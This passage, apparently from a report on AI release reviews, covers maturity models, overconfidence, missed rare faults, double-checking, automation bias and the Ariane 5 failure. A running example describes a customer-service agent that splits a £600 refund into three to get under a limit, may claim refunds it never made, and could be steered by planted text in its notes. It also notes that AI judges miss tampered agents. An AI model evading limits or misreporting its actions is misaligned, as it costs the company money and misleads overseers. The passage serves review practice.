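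Blank or perfunctory answers may mean that people think the question doesn't apply to them. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of practitioners who doubted that responsible-AI work concerned them, some participants in the baseline group left a section on harms empty or referred back to the examples they were given. Participants who read more memorable stories about possible harms reflected on them more. A reviewer at the electricity company could introduce the question about the refund tool with the story of the £600 claim that the agent split into three.

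Airlines had a similar problem with pilots who skipped items they considered redundant. Madaio and colleagues recount that researchers responded by recommending, among other things, that one pilot read out each item and the other confirm it. At its last gate, the electricity company can likewise have the independent reviewer read out each question and the engineer open the test record to confirm the answer.

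## Grading systems and organisations with maturity models

A company that runs hundreds of machine-learning models can't have an independent reviewer go through a full checklist for each one, and a company that buys a model rarely sees how the supplier's engineers work. Managers in both positions often use a maturity model, which is a scale of levels for how developed a system or an organisation's process is, with requirements for each level.

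### From software to machine learning

The best-known scale is the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for software, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. *Characterizing machine learning process* (Akkiraju, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) summarises its five levels.

| Level | State of the organisation |
|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Nobody controls the process, so nobody can improve it in an orderly way |
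| 2. Repeatable | Managers control commitments, costs, schedules and changes, and results are stable |
| 3. Defined | The organisation has defined its process and follows it consistently |
| 4. Managed | It measures the process itself, beyond cost and schedule |
| 5. Optimising | It has what it needs to keep improving the process |

The levels describe how an organisation works. A level 5 company can still write a bad program, though in theory it will do so less often.

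Akkiraju and colleagues at IBM reinterpreted the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) for machine learning because a model learns from data and usually needs several rounds of improvement before it is accurate enough. They write that managers in an immature organisation ask data scientists for a "world-class" face-recognition model, while managers in a mature one specify the groups of people the model must recognise, the test datasets and the minimum accuracy, such as 90%. In a mature organisation, the person who leads the training also never sees the test cases. Both habits help a reviewer, because the team can't redefine success after seeing the results. The IBM researchers based these recommendations on their own experience of building models.

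In *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) tried to measure maturity at Microsoft. They received survey responses from 551 employees about the two stages of work, such as data cleaning or deployment, on which each spent the most time. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that their team had goals for the stage, did it consistently, documented it, automated it, measured it and kept improving it. The average of the six ratings is the stage's maturity index.

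For every stage, the index correlated positively with respondents' ratings of how effective their team's practices were (0.50 to 0.76). But the same person gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, so an engineer with a high opinion of the team would have scored it higher on both. The study did not compare the index with how well the models worked.

Cloud providers have published simpler scales that grade automation. In Google Cloud's *MLOps*, people do every step by hand at level 0. At level 1, software retrains the model when new data arrives, and at level 2 it also builds, tests and deploys the training pipeline. Google says the levels reflect the "velocity of training new models" and that manual work may be enough for models that rarely change. Microsoft's *Machine Learning operations maturity model* runs from level 0, which has no automation, to level 4, where the model's results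 in production trigger retraining and software releases the new version.

Automation can help a reviewer. At Microsoft's level 3, engineers can trace a deployed model back to its original data. But frequent automated releases can also make a review out of date. If the electricity company let software retrain and release its agent every week, the test results in its register would lapse every week unless the software also repeated the tests. A company that retrains by hand twice a year and tests carefully each time would have a lower maturity level but a better-reviewed agent.

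### Grading an organisation or grading one system

A company at CMM level 4 may run one excellent model and one that nobody has looked at for years. A finance director can't tell from the organisation's grade which of them is about to go live, but could tell from a grade for the individual system, such as a technology readiness level. Organisation-level grades are more useful for choosing a supplier or planning next year's training budget.

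Some maturity models grade teams. *The data-driven development of a maturity model for machine learning teams* (Deve, 2024) arranges 45 engineering practices into levels, partly according to how many of 139 teams had adopted each one. How common a practice is may have little to do with how much it matters. Teams that tried the model found it useful but said it did not fully represent their maturity.

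Despite its name, the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *Machine Learning Maturity Model* is a checklist for buyers and has no levels. It contains eight criteria and a list of "red flags", such as a supplier that has no reasonable way to restore an earlier model. The electricity company could put these questions to the supplier of its base model. Most of them are about whether the supplier has a process, so after a "yes" the company would still have to find out whether the supplier used that process on the model it is selling.

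### Booking.com's framework

The travel company Booking.com runs hundreds of machine-learning systems and grades each one. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) divides quality into seven characteristics and 25 sub-characteristics.

| Characteristic | Sub-characteristics | One of the full requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Accuracy, effectiveness, responsiveness, usability | The system beats a baseline, and the team validates its input data |
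| Economy | Cost effectiveness, efficiency | The system earns more than it costs to train and run |
| Robustness | Availability, resilience, adaptability, scalability | At most 10% of the system's pipelines fail in a quarter |
| Productionizability | Repeatability, monitoring | The team monitors performance, other metrics and changes in the inputs |
| Modifiability | Maintainability, modularity, testability, operability | Tests cover at least 80% of the code |
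| Comprehensibility | Discoverability, readability, traceability, understandability | The documentation is complete |
| Responsibility | Explainability, fairness, ownership, standards compliance, vulnerability | Someone has checked the system for undesired biases and found none |

Fourteen of the sub-characteristics have a minimal requirement as well as a full one. For testability, the minimal requirement is that tests cover 20% of the code. The other eleven, including fairness and ownership, have only a full requirement. A system that meets the full requirement has a gap *g* of 0, one that meets only the minimal requirement has a gap of 1, and one that meets neither has a gap of 2. With *N* sub-characteristics, the quality score is

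*Q* = 100(1 − Σ*g* / (2*N*)).

Suppose a system meets every full requirement except the one for fairness, because nobody has checked it for bias. Its gaps add up to 2, so *Q* = 100(1 − 2/50) = 96. A system whose only gaps are small ones in readability and modularity, because its code is slightly untidy, would also score 96. A manager who saw only the scores would have no reason to treat the two systems differently.

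Castelli and colleagues therefore add five maturity levels, each with its own requirements. These include fairness, ownership and compliance with standards from level 1, some testing of the code from level 2, monitoring from level 3, explainability from level 4 and cost effectiveness at level 5. The system that nobody has checked for bias fails even level 1, despite its score of 96. The ML Test Score uses the lowest section score, whereas Booking.com keeps the average and adds separate requirements for each level.

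The level that a system must reach depends on its importance to the business.

| Business criticality | Meaning | Expected level |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | The company is still experimenting with the system | 1 |
| Production, non-critical | An experiment has shown a moderate business impact | 3 |
| Production, critical | An experiment has shown a large business impact | 5 |

A production system is critical if it receives more requests than about two-thirds of the company's production systems, if more than four teams or products depend on it, if it generates more than 1% of yearly revenue, or if it is strategically important. Levels 2 and 4 mark progress between the required levels.

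These conditions measure a system's value to Booking.com, but a system can do serious harm without being valuable. The electricity company's agent earns no revenue, and few teams depend on it. The company has no other systems, so it can't compare the agent's requests with theirs. Unless somebody declared the agent strategic, it could count as non-critical and need only level 3, even though it pays out money. At that level, it could pass with a large gap in explainability, again with a score of 96. The finance director should instead set the expected level by the worst loss the agent could plausibly cause.

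The levels also can't make up for a weak check or a missing question. A team that tests for bias on fifty easy cases and finds none could claim to meet the full requirement for fairness. The "vulnerability" requirement is to filter bots out of the input data, which would not stop a customer from planting a false instruction in a message. Castelli and colleagues acknowledge that generative systems bring new security threats and need different criteria, and recommend assessing the base model as well as the whole application. Their definition of a system includes the software around the model, but the 25 requirements apply to the system as a whole, so they can miss the system prompt and the training grader, as the ML Test Score and Microsoft's checklist do.

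### What happened at Booking.com

The rollout took two years. One of the first problems was finding all the systems, because some ran outside the central platform and lacked documentation. The company built a registry of its models, and software can now use it to assess almost every sub-characteristic automatically. Someone still has to read the code to assess readability and modularity.

Finding owners was also difficult. The company had assigned models to teams automatically, so some teams had inherited systems that they didn't know about or couldn't maintain. Castelli and colleagues describe a model that recommended departure airports for flights. Three different teams maintained the model, the page that displayed its recommendations and the data it used. When one data source failed, the model began recommending the most popular airport. A later review found gaps in ownership, testing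 and monitoring. Filling them earlier could have helped the teams notice the failure sooner.

The assessments also revealed production systems that nobody had scheduled for retraining. When the company ran experiments comparing these systems with cheap, simple alternatives, most of the systems did no better, although they had done better in earlier tests. The company ran similar comparisons for old systems without a clear owner and removed dozens of them as a result. Business results improved in some of these experiments. The experiments are the best evidence for the framework because they measure customers' behaviour and don't rely on the framework's own score.

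Scores also rose for every system in the voluntary rollout, and the number of low-scoring systems fell. Accuracy, testing, readability and documentation improved markedly, while monitoring remained weak enough that Booking.com built a shared tool for it. These results are harder to interpret, partly because department leaders received monthly reports comparing their systems with the company average. Castelli and colleagues describe this as an "implicit leaderboard", and it gave teams a reason to raise the score whether or not the system got better. The company also relaxed some requirements after teams complained that they were arbitrary or too strict. The paper does not compare the number of failures before and after the rollout, or between departments that joined early and late.

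### A maturity model built on NIST's framework

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) turns NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into a questionnaire of 60 statements under nine topics. A typical statement is "We regularly evaluate and document security issues related to our AI systems". Evaluators can score a whole organisation or each of its systems, and can skip statements that don't yet apply.

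They rate each statement low (1 point), medium (2) or high (3) on three measures. Coverage is how much of the relevant NIST guidance the activity addresses. Robustness is whether trained people with enough resources do the activity regularly, under a company-wide policy that adapts to change. Input diversity is how many kinds of people inside and outside the organisation contribute. The total converts to a score as follows.

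| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

If the electricity company covers every kind of security risk and does so reliably, but never consults anyone outside its engineering team, it gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points and a score of 3.

Evaluators then average the scores for each of NIST's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company that scores well only on "govern" may have written policies that nobody follows. Averages can hide a serious gap here too, such as a score of 1 for security. Dotan and colleagues also let evaluators average by subject, which would expose that gap if the evaluators had scored each statement individually.

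The evidence column is the most useful part for a reviewer. Evaluators must explain each score and distinguish finding no evidence of an activity from finding evidence that nobody does it. Dotan and colleagues expect different evaluators to give quite different scores, so the explanations matter more than the numbers. They also say that the model grades processes, not outcomes. A company could score highly for evaluating fairness while running an unfair model, and could use its score to give false assurance.

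The newest scale, the AI Adoption Maturity Model, comes from the institute that created the CMM. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU’s Software Engineering Institute and Accenture Release New Framework To Help Organizations*, from June 2026, reports that the model's developers reviewed more than 100 existing AI maturity efforts, surveyed nearly 600 practitioners and ran pilots at several Fortune 500 companies. The model has eight dimensions, including risk and governance, and five levels from "exploratory" to "future-ready". It grades how well an organisation can adopt AI and get value from it, so a "future-ready" organisation could still have a particular agent that isn't ready for customers.

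### From a mature process to a well-reviewed release

Anyone who relies on an organisation's maturity level when approving a release assumes that a good process has produced a good product. The strongest support for this assumption comes from software without machine learning. In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011) studied 7,545 defects that one firm recorded over twenty years while building an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code. The firm rose from CMM level 1 to level 5 in that time. Defects were less likely to be severe at higher levels, even after the researchers controlled for each project's size, complexity and clarity.

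Studying one firm and one system removes many differences that would confuse a comparison between companies, though tools and staff also change over twenty years. The benefit was larger for big or complex projects and smaller where the requirements were unclear, which limits what the result implies for machine learning. Companies train models largely for tasks that they can't specify exactly, such as being helpful to an angry customer.

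The US Defense Department had a worse experience with CMMI, the CMM's successor, among its own suppliers. *Improving the Integrity of the CMMI Product Suite* (Schaeffer, Osiecki and colleagues, 2007) reports that some suppliers worked below the level they had earned, and some did not use their appraised process on new projects. Appraisers had not always sampled enough of an organisation to justify its grade, and grades never expired. CMMI's sponsors then limited grades to three years, required suppliers to disclose which projects the appraisers had sampled, and barred lead appraisers from grading their own organisation.

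In an assumption register, a supplier's maturity level is at best a known property of the projects that appraisers examined, and an assumption for every other project. In their guidebook for buyers, *Understanding and Leveraging a Supplier's CMMI Efforts*, Elm, Dutton and colleagues (2007) warn that high ratings alone do not guarantee a programme's success. The Defense Department preferred a profile with a separate level for each process area, because a buyer could then check the areas that mattered to its own project.

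There is even less evidence for machine learning. Amershi and colleagues compared maturity with engineers' opinions, Deve asked teams whether the maturity model suited them, and Castelli and colleagues mainly tracked their own score. None tested whether systems with higher maturity levels fail less often after release, or whether their reviews leave fewer components unexamined. A researcher could do this by recording levels before launch and counting failures afterwards in systems of similar size and risk.

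A high maturity level could even make a release worse if it makes reviewers less careful. The chance that a component goes live with a serious fault is *p* × *m*, where *p* is the chance that it has such a fault and *m* is the chance that the review misses it. If *p* is 10% and *m* is 20%, the result is 2%. Suppose a more mature process halves *p* to 5%, but reviewers test less because they trust the process, and *m* rises to 60%. The result is then 3%, which leaves customers worse off.

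Those figures are invented, and the studies of machine-learning maturity did not measure whether reviewers behave this way. But buyers of military software did trust maturity levels too much. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many programmes asked bidders for a maturity level although the department had no policy requiring one, and that buyers had unrealistic expectations of what they could learn from it. *The Value of High Maturity to the Customer*, from the Software Engineering Institute, describes level 3 as the most commonly used "and abused" rating.

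Defenders of maturity models can reply that no company has enough reviewers to examine everything, and that a rough ranking is a better way to choose what to review than habit. Booking.com's experience supports this: people used its assessments to find systems that had no working owner, and a company-wide gap justified building a shared monitoring tool. The Defense Department also continued to promote CMMI for internal improvement while placing little weight on the ratings.

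This is a good argument for using levels to decide where to look first, but not for skipping a component because its maker has a high level. If the electricity company's supplier presents a maturity certificate, the company should ask when the appraisal took place, which projects the appraisers sampled and whether the appraisal covered the team that trained the base model. Even if all three answers are satisfactory, the certificate doesn't verify anything the company has assumed about the model.

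## Why reviewers leave components unexamined

Reviewers can easily cite a maturity certificate as a reason to skip the base model, and they can find a different reason to skip most other components of the electricity company's agent. Many of these reasons are good, but in a meeting it can be hard to tell them from bad ones.

### Seven grounds for passing over a component

| Ground | At the electricity company | Sound if | Unsound if |
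|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier tested it | The base model comes with a long test report | The tests cover the version the company runs and the job it will do | The supplier tested general conversation, and the agent will handle billing disputes |
| It has not changed | The system prompt is the one from the staff trial | Its hash matches, and everything that works with it is also the same | The supplier has since updated the model that reads the prompt |
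| It is not the model | The refund tool is ordinary software | Someone else has reviewed it for use by an agent | Nobody has tried sending it three requests for one claim |
| It is only for testing | A test account can issue refunds above £200 | The account does not exist in the release version | The account still works after launch |
| Another team covers it | The security team looks after the activity monitor | A named person there has examined it for this agent, and the reviewers have seen the result | The security team checks that the monitor runs and expects customer service to read the alerts |
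| It has never failed | Engineers have always managed to restore the previous version | They have done it often, under similar conditions, and would have noticed a failure | They have hardly ever done it |
| The evidence against it is only an impression | A clerk in the trial says the agent "sounds as if it has paid when it hasn't" | Someone has turned the complaint into a test and found nothing | The evidence in its favour is no better |

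A supplier's tests often measure accuracy, but an accurate component can still do harm. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) describes a car that keeps to its lane by locating the painted lines. If its training data left out roadworks, the car may correctly measure its distance from the old, removed lines and drift into the next lane. The electricity company's base model could likewise read last year's tariff correctly and quote a customer the wrong price. The supplier's report would not have shown this risk, because the model did what the supplier had tested.

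Nurses also shorten checks because they think nothing has changed. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, one nurse saw no need to fully recheck a familiar dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". But the same dose can become wrong if the child's kidneys get worse, just as a system prompt can stop working when the model behind it changes.

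A clean record may be too short to show that a component is reliable. Three successful restores of an old version, for example, are weak evidence, because a procedure that fails 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Even a long record is weak evidence if failures tend to go unreported. A refund tool that occasionally pays twice will attract few complaints, because the customers who notice have gained money.

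Reviewers are right to be careful with impressions, which can come from one memorable conversation. But somebody could check for the fault the clerk described by comparing a hundred of the agent's replies with the billing records. If nobody has, reviewers who believe the agent reports refunds honestly are also relying on an impression, one that is more convenient for them than the clerk's.

### What eight small risks add up to

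Suppose the reviewers skip eight of the twelve components, and each has a 2% chance of a serious fault. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁸ ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

A finance director might accept any one of these risks but refuse a combined 15% chance of launching with a serious fault. If the reviewers justify each omission separately, nobody has to decide whether the combined risk is acceptable.

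The 2% is a guess, and people tend to be too sure of such guesses. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 50 to 1, they should have been wrong about 2% of the time, but they were wrong 32% of the time. They were not experts, but in another study seven internationally known engineers were also overconfident when they predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. If the true chance of a fault is 5% per component instead of 2%, the chance of at least one fault among the eight components rises to 34%, and at 10% it rises to 57%.

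The eight components may also share a cause of failure. For example, the documents that reassured the reviewers might all describe an older release. In the table, each component's chance of a fault stays at about 2%, and only the relationship between the faults changes.

| How the faults are related | At least one fault | All eight faulty |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 16% | 0% |
| They are independent | 15% | Almost 0% |
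| A shared cause has a 1% chance of affecting all eight, and each also has its own 1% chance | 9% | 1% |
| They always occur together | 2% | 2% |

The average number of faults is about 0.16 in every row. When faults tend to occur together, the company is more likely to launch with no faults, but if there is one fault, there are probably several. In the third row, if a reviewer finds a fault in one skipped component, the chance of a fault in any other is about 51%, compared with 2% if the faults were independent. Finding one fault is therefore a reason to go back to everything the team skipped on similar grounds.

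Dependence is more dangerous when one component is supposed to catch another's failure. Suppose the company loses a large sum only if the refund tool exceeds its limit and the activity monitor also misses the payments. If each fault has a 2% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 0.04%. If both components read the limit from the same settings file, and a typing error there is the only thing that can go wrong, the chance of both is 2%. Slovic and colleagues mention a nuclear plant at Browns Ferry, Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because the builders had not kept the systems' control cables apart.

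### Branches missing from a fault tree

In 1978 the same three researchers published an experiment on whether people notice that a list of possible failures is incomplete. They gave college students a diagram, called a fault tree, that sorted the causes of a car not starting into branches. The full tree had six branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a version with three of the six removed. All the students estimated how many out of 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

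Students who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing branches' share to "other". Slovic and colleagues report how much the students added, and give results for professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Group | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if nothing were forgotten | Actual "other" | Part of the increase that people made |
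|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. By the measure in the last column, the mechanics did noticeably better, though the groups were small and the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. A short list can therefore make a system look safer.

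The experiment suggests that a reviewer who knows software well may believe the component list's twelve rows cover nearly everything, even when the agent's saved notes are missing. The comparison is inexact. Some people in the experiment may have thought of an ignition fault but counted it under "battery". They also had only a sheet of paper, whereas a reviewer can question the engineers and trace a message. On the other hand, everyone in the experiment was familiar with cars, while few reviewers have seen many AI agents fail.

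### Looking for faults that are rare

Reviewers can also miss a fault in a component they do examine, especially if they have to read a thousand good conversations to find one bad one. In a 2005 study, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

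Experts doing their ordinary work show the same pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session, according to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, a news report on the study. The rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap, since people may concentrate harder in a study than on a working day.

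People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer "nothing there", although they were no worse at telling targets from non-targets. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The average effect may be an overestimate, because smaller studies reported larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due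 to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention.

For the electricity company, this matters most where people repeat the same judgement many times. If ten of 1,000 saved conversations contain a false promise of a refund, a reviewer who misses 30% of them will miss three. Staff who approve large refunds face the same difficulty, since nearly every request they see is in order. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger effect when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Someone who investigates the activity monitor's alerts gets this kind of feedback, and after many false alarms may become too ready to dismiss the next alert. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a reviewer will decide to examine the training grader at all, because that decision is made once and with time to think.

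### When a second person checks

The natural way to catch one person's mistakes is to have a second person check the work. Hospitals have required these checks for decades when nurses give medicines to children, so there is a good deal of evidence on how they work in practice.

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Of these, 36 (1%) got an independent check, in which the second nurse works without hints from the first. Another 92.5% got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second, such as the expected answer. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

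Where the rules required a double-check, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a check as without (plausible range 0.65 to 1.21), which is not a statistically significant difference. Hardly any of the checks were independent, so this result applies to primed checks and leaves independent ones almost untested. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a systematic review, likewise found too little evidence that two checkers do better than one. Most of the studies it compared had not established whether the checks were independent.

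A second person can look at an error and still approve it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, the nurses' double-checks could have stopped 29 mistakes, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

In most model reviews, the person doing the second check probably knows the expected answer beforehand. For example, an engineer says that the output filter for addresses passed all 600 tests, opens the report at the right page, and asks the reviewer to confirm the number. The reviewer will catch a misquoted figure but not an unsuitable set of tests. Reading the checklist aloud together at the last gate is similarly limited, since it catches skipped questions more reliably than wrong answers. For an independent check, the reviewer should choose some model replies before seeing the engineer's results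 and decide alone which of them reveal an address.

The comparison with nursing is imperfect. A nurse checks a dose against a written order, but a reviewer often has to decide what the right answer would be, and may depend even more on the engineer's account of it.

### When an AI model does the checking

A language model can read every saved conversation without lapses in attention, which makes it seem useful for finding rare faults, but people may trust its verdicts too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms and told them an AI system had produced the ratings. The researchers had deliberately made some of them wrong.

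| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A staff member who sees "no problem found" above a transcript is in a similar position, except that they can check the billing records to see whether the refund went out before they look at the AI model's verdict.

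Using several AI reviewers adds less protection than their number suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, two models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The electricity company should therefore be wary of checking its agent with the same base model the agent runs on, and should not assume that a rival's model would make unrelated mistakes. The study used mostly test questions with fixed answers, so the figure for judging customer conversations could be quite different.

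An AI reviewer also needs to see the right material. In Su and colleagues' tests, the AI judges passed most of the altered agents because they lacked it, and a more capable judge would have had the same trouble. If the company gives an AI reviewer only the agent's replies, it can't expect the reviewer to notice a changed refund limit.

How people divide the work with the AI reviewer matters too. If it misses 20% of the bad replies and staff read only the replies it flags, they can correct its false alarms but will never see the bad replies it missed. If they also read a random sample of the replies it passed, they can at least estimate how many it misses.

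### Deadlines, team boundaries and scope

Some components would go unexamined even if every reviewer were attentive and sceptical, because of how the company organises the work. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 interview and survey studies from 2010 to 2022, with more than 4,758 participants. Four of the problems it reports are relevant to what a review leaves out.

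| Problem that practitioners reported | Studies, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Teams plan for monitoring and later changes only after launch | 15 |
| Teams find it hard to move from thinking about the model to thinking about the whole system | 11 |
| Internal security and privacy rules restrict who can use the data | 10 |
| Teams often neglect to test how models interact, the data pipeline and the whole system | 8 |

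These numbers count studies that mention a problem, so they don't show what share of teams have it. Many of the studies were about something else, and all of them predate today's AI agents. Across the studies, practitioners concentrated on the data and the model. Some systems failed even though the model's result was correct, because the software around it handled errors badly.

The people who build a system usually have the first say in what its review will cover. The engineers who trained the electricity company's agent will naturally list the training data, the model and its test scores, since they spent the year on those. They may leave out the billing connection because they think of it as a service they use. Anyone who reads their list afterwards may then fail to notice the omission, as the students with the shortened fault tree did.

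Boundaries between teams create gaps in review that no single team can see. For example, an agent's engineers may think the security team tests the activity monitor, when the security team has checked only that it is running. A gap of this kind affected Booking.com's airport recommender. Privacy rules can also leave components unexamined. If an outside reviewer isn't allowed to read customers' calls, fine-tuning data drawn from those calls may get no independent review, even though everyone involved followed the rules.

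The launch date can also leave components unexamined. Nahar and colleagues report that machine-learning work is hard to schedule because nobody knows in advance how many attempts a good model will take. Review comes last, so it tends to be cut short when earlier work runs late. If training overruns by two weeks and the spring launch date stays fixed, a four-week review shrinks to two. The reviewers will probably keep the tests that already have scripts, most of which test the model, and drop those that somebody would still have to write, such as a test of the refund tool with a slow billing system. On the children's wards, too, a shortage of people and time was one reason nurses used primed checks.

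People who object to skipping a test visibly delay a launch to prevent a failure that may never happen. They also risk the reputation for troublemaking that Madaio and colleagues heard about in their interviews. None of these studies measured how many components reviewers miss because of a deadline or a team boundary, so the case for organisational causes is plausible and consistent but not quantified.

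### The case for leaving things out

Giving every component equal attention would be a poor use of a short review. Suppose the table of opening hours has a 10% chance of an error that would cost the company £500 in complaints, and the refund tool has a 2% chance of one that would cost £200,000. The expected loss is £50 for the table and £4,000 for the refund tool. The table is five times as likely to be wrong, but a day spent reviewing the refund tool is worth far more, provided that a day's review is about as likely to find an error in either component if there is one.

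Checking everything also takes time. Each double-check at the children's hospital took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, and the compulsory ones brought no measurable benefit. For 1,577 doses, the rules left the choice to the nurses, who double-checked 26% of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they chose to double-check than for the rest. This may be because the nurses recognised which doses needed a second look, or because the nurses who chose to check were more careful, but the study can't show which. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices replied to the systematic review in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, which argues for using independent checks judiciously.

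There is also some evidence against selective checking. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a 2026 survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies, found that units that double-checked the preparation of only the most dangerous drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Checking fewer drugs may not be the cause, because units with no double-check at all did not differ significantly from those that checked everything. Units that had already had many errors may have introduced checks for dangerous drugs in response. The survey also relied on the units' own reports and did not adjust for other differences between them.

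A stronger objection is that reviewers have to choose what to skip before they have examined it, when they know least about it and all the biases above can affect the choice. This is a good reason to rank components by consequence and to give little weight to a feeling that a fault is unlikely. Reviewers can usually work out the worst a component could do from what it has access to. For example, the refund tool can move money, and a faulty output filter could reveal a customer's address to a stranger. To judge how likely a fault is, reviewers need evidence about the component, which they lack if nobody has examined it. Ranking by consequence still fails if a component has an effect that nobody foresaw, as when text in a harmless-looking store of notes leads the agent to pay.

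Reviewers should describe each omission specifically enough that someone else can dispute it. "Low risk" is too vague. For the opening hours, the electricity company's register might read: "Not examined. The worst outcome is a wasted journey to a closed office. Reopen if the agent starts booking appointments." The entry should also name the person who decided. For the activity monitor, reviewers would have to write that an unread alert could let thirty refunds go to one address, and they may then find it easier to spend the afternoon testing the monitor.

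## Cases in which an unexamined part failed

A component left out of testing for a recorded reason can still fail. The engineers of the Ariane 5 rocket had four reasons for leaving its navigation units out of their main simulation. After the rocket broke up on its first flight, an independent official inquiry found those reasons technically valid. The more recent cases here involve AI companies and rest mostly on the companies' own accounts, which are detailed, but each company chose what to include.

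### Ariane 5's navigation units, 1996

Ariane 5 carried two identical inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was in use and the other was on standby. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the supplier had tested the hardware under conditions harsher than Ariane 5 was expected to meet. The software converted some large numbers to a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing above 32,767, and a number that didn't fit would stop the computer. The programmers knew of this weakness, found seven variables at risk, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload, because they believed these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three depended on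 the rocket's horizontal velocity, and its margin existed only on Ariane 4's flight path. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's path out of the computer's specification, so nobody tested the computer against it. The Board added that the volume of documents hid the assumption about the three variables from outside reviewers.

The engineers had planned to put the real units into the full-system simulation, but in 1992 they decided to use a software imitation. They considered the units already fully qualified and doubted that artificial test signals could be precise enough. They also needed a model to imitate equipment failures, and the unit worked in one-millisecond steps while the simulator worked in six-millisecond steps. The Board accepted these points but replied that a system test is supposed to check the whole system for its particular use. A less precise test with the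 real units would have been better.

On 4 June 1996, a function that aligns Ariane 5's inertial reference units before lift-off kept running during the flight. Earlier Ariane rockets had needed this in case of a late hold in the countdown, but Ariane 5 did not. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, which caused a number in the function to overflow. The backup unit shut down, and the active one followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limits. Having two units protected the rocket against a random hardware failure but not against a software error, because both ran the same software.

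In its statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to switch the function off after lift-off, use real equipment in tests wherever possible, simulate real flight paths and reappraise all the software. The Inquiry Board told reviewers to identify every implicit assumption about the values a piece of equipment would supply, and to consider "the substance of arguments" instead of checking that someone had done a verification. The Board's diagnosis is unusually well supported, because simulations with the actual flight path reproduced the failure.

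### A reward based on users' ratings, 2025

The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable included a new training reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This reward served much the same purpose as the electricity company's training grader.

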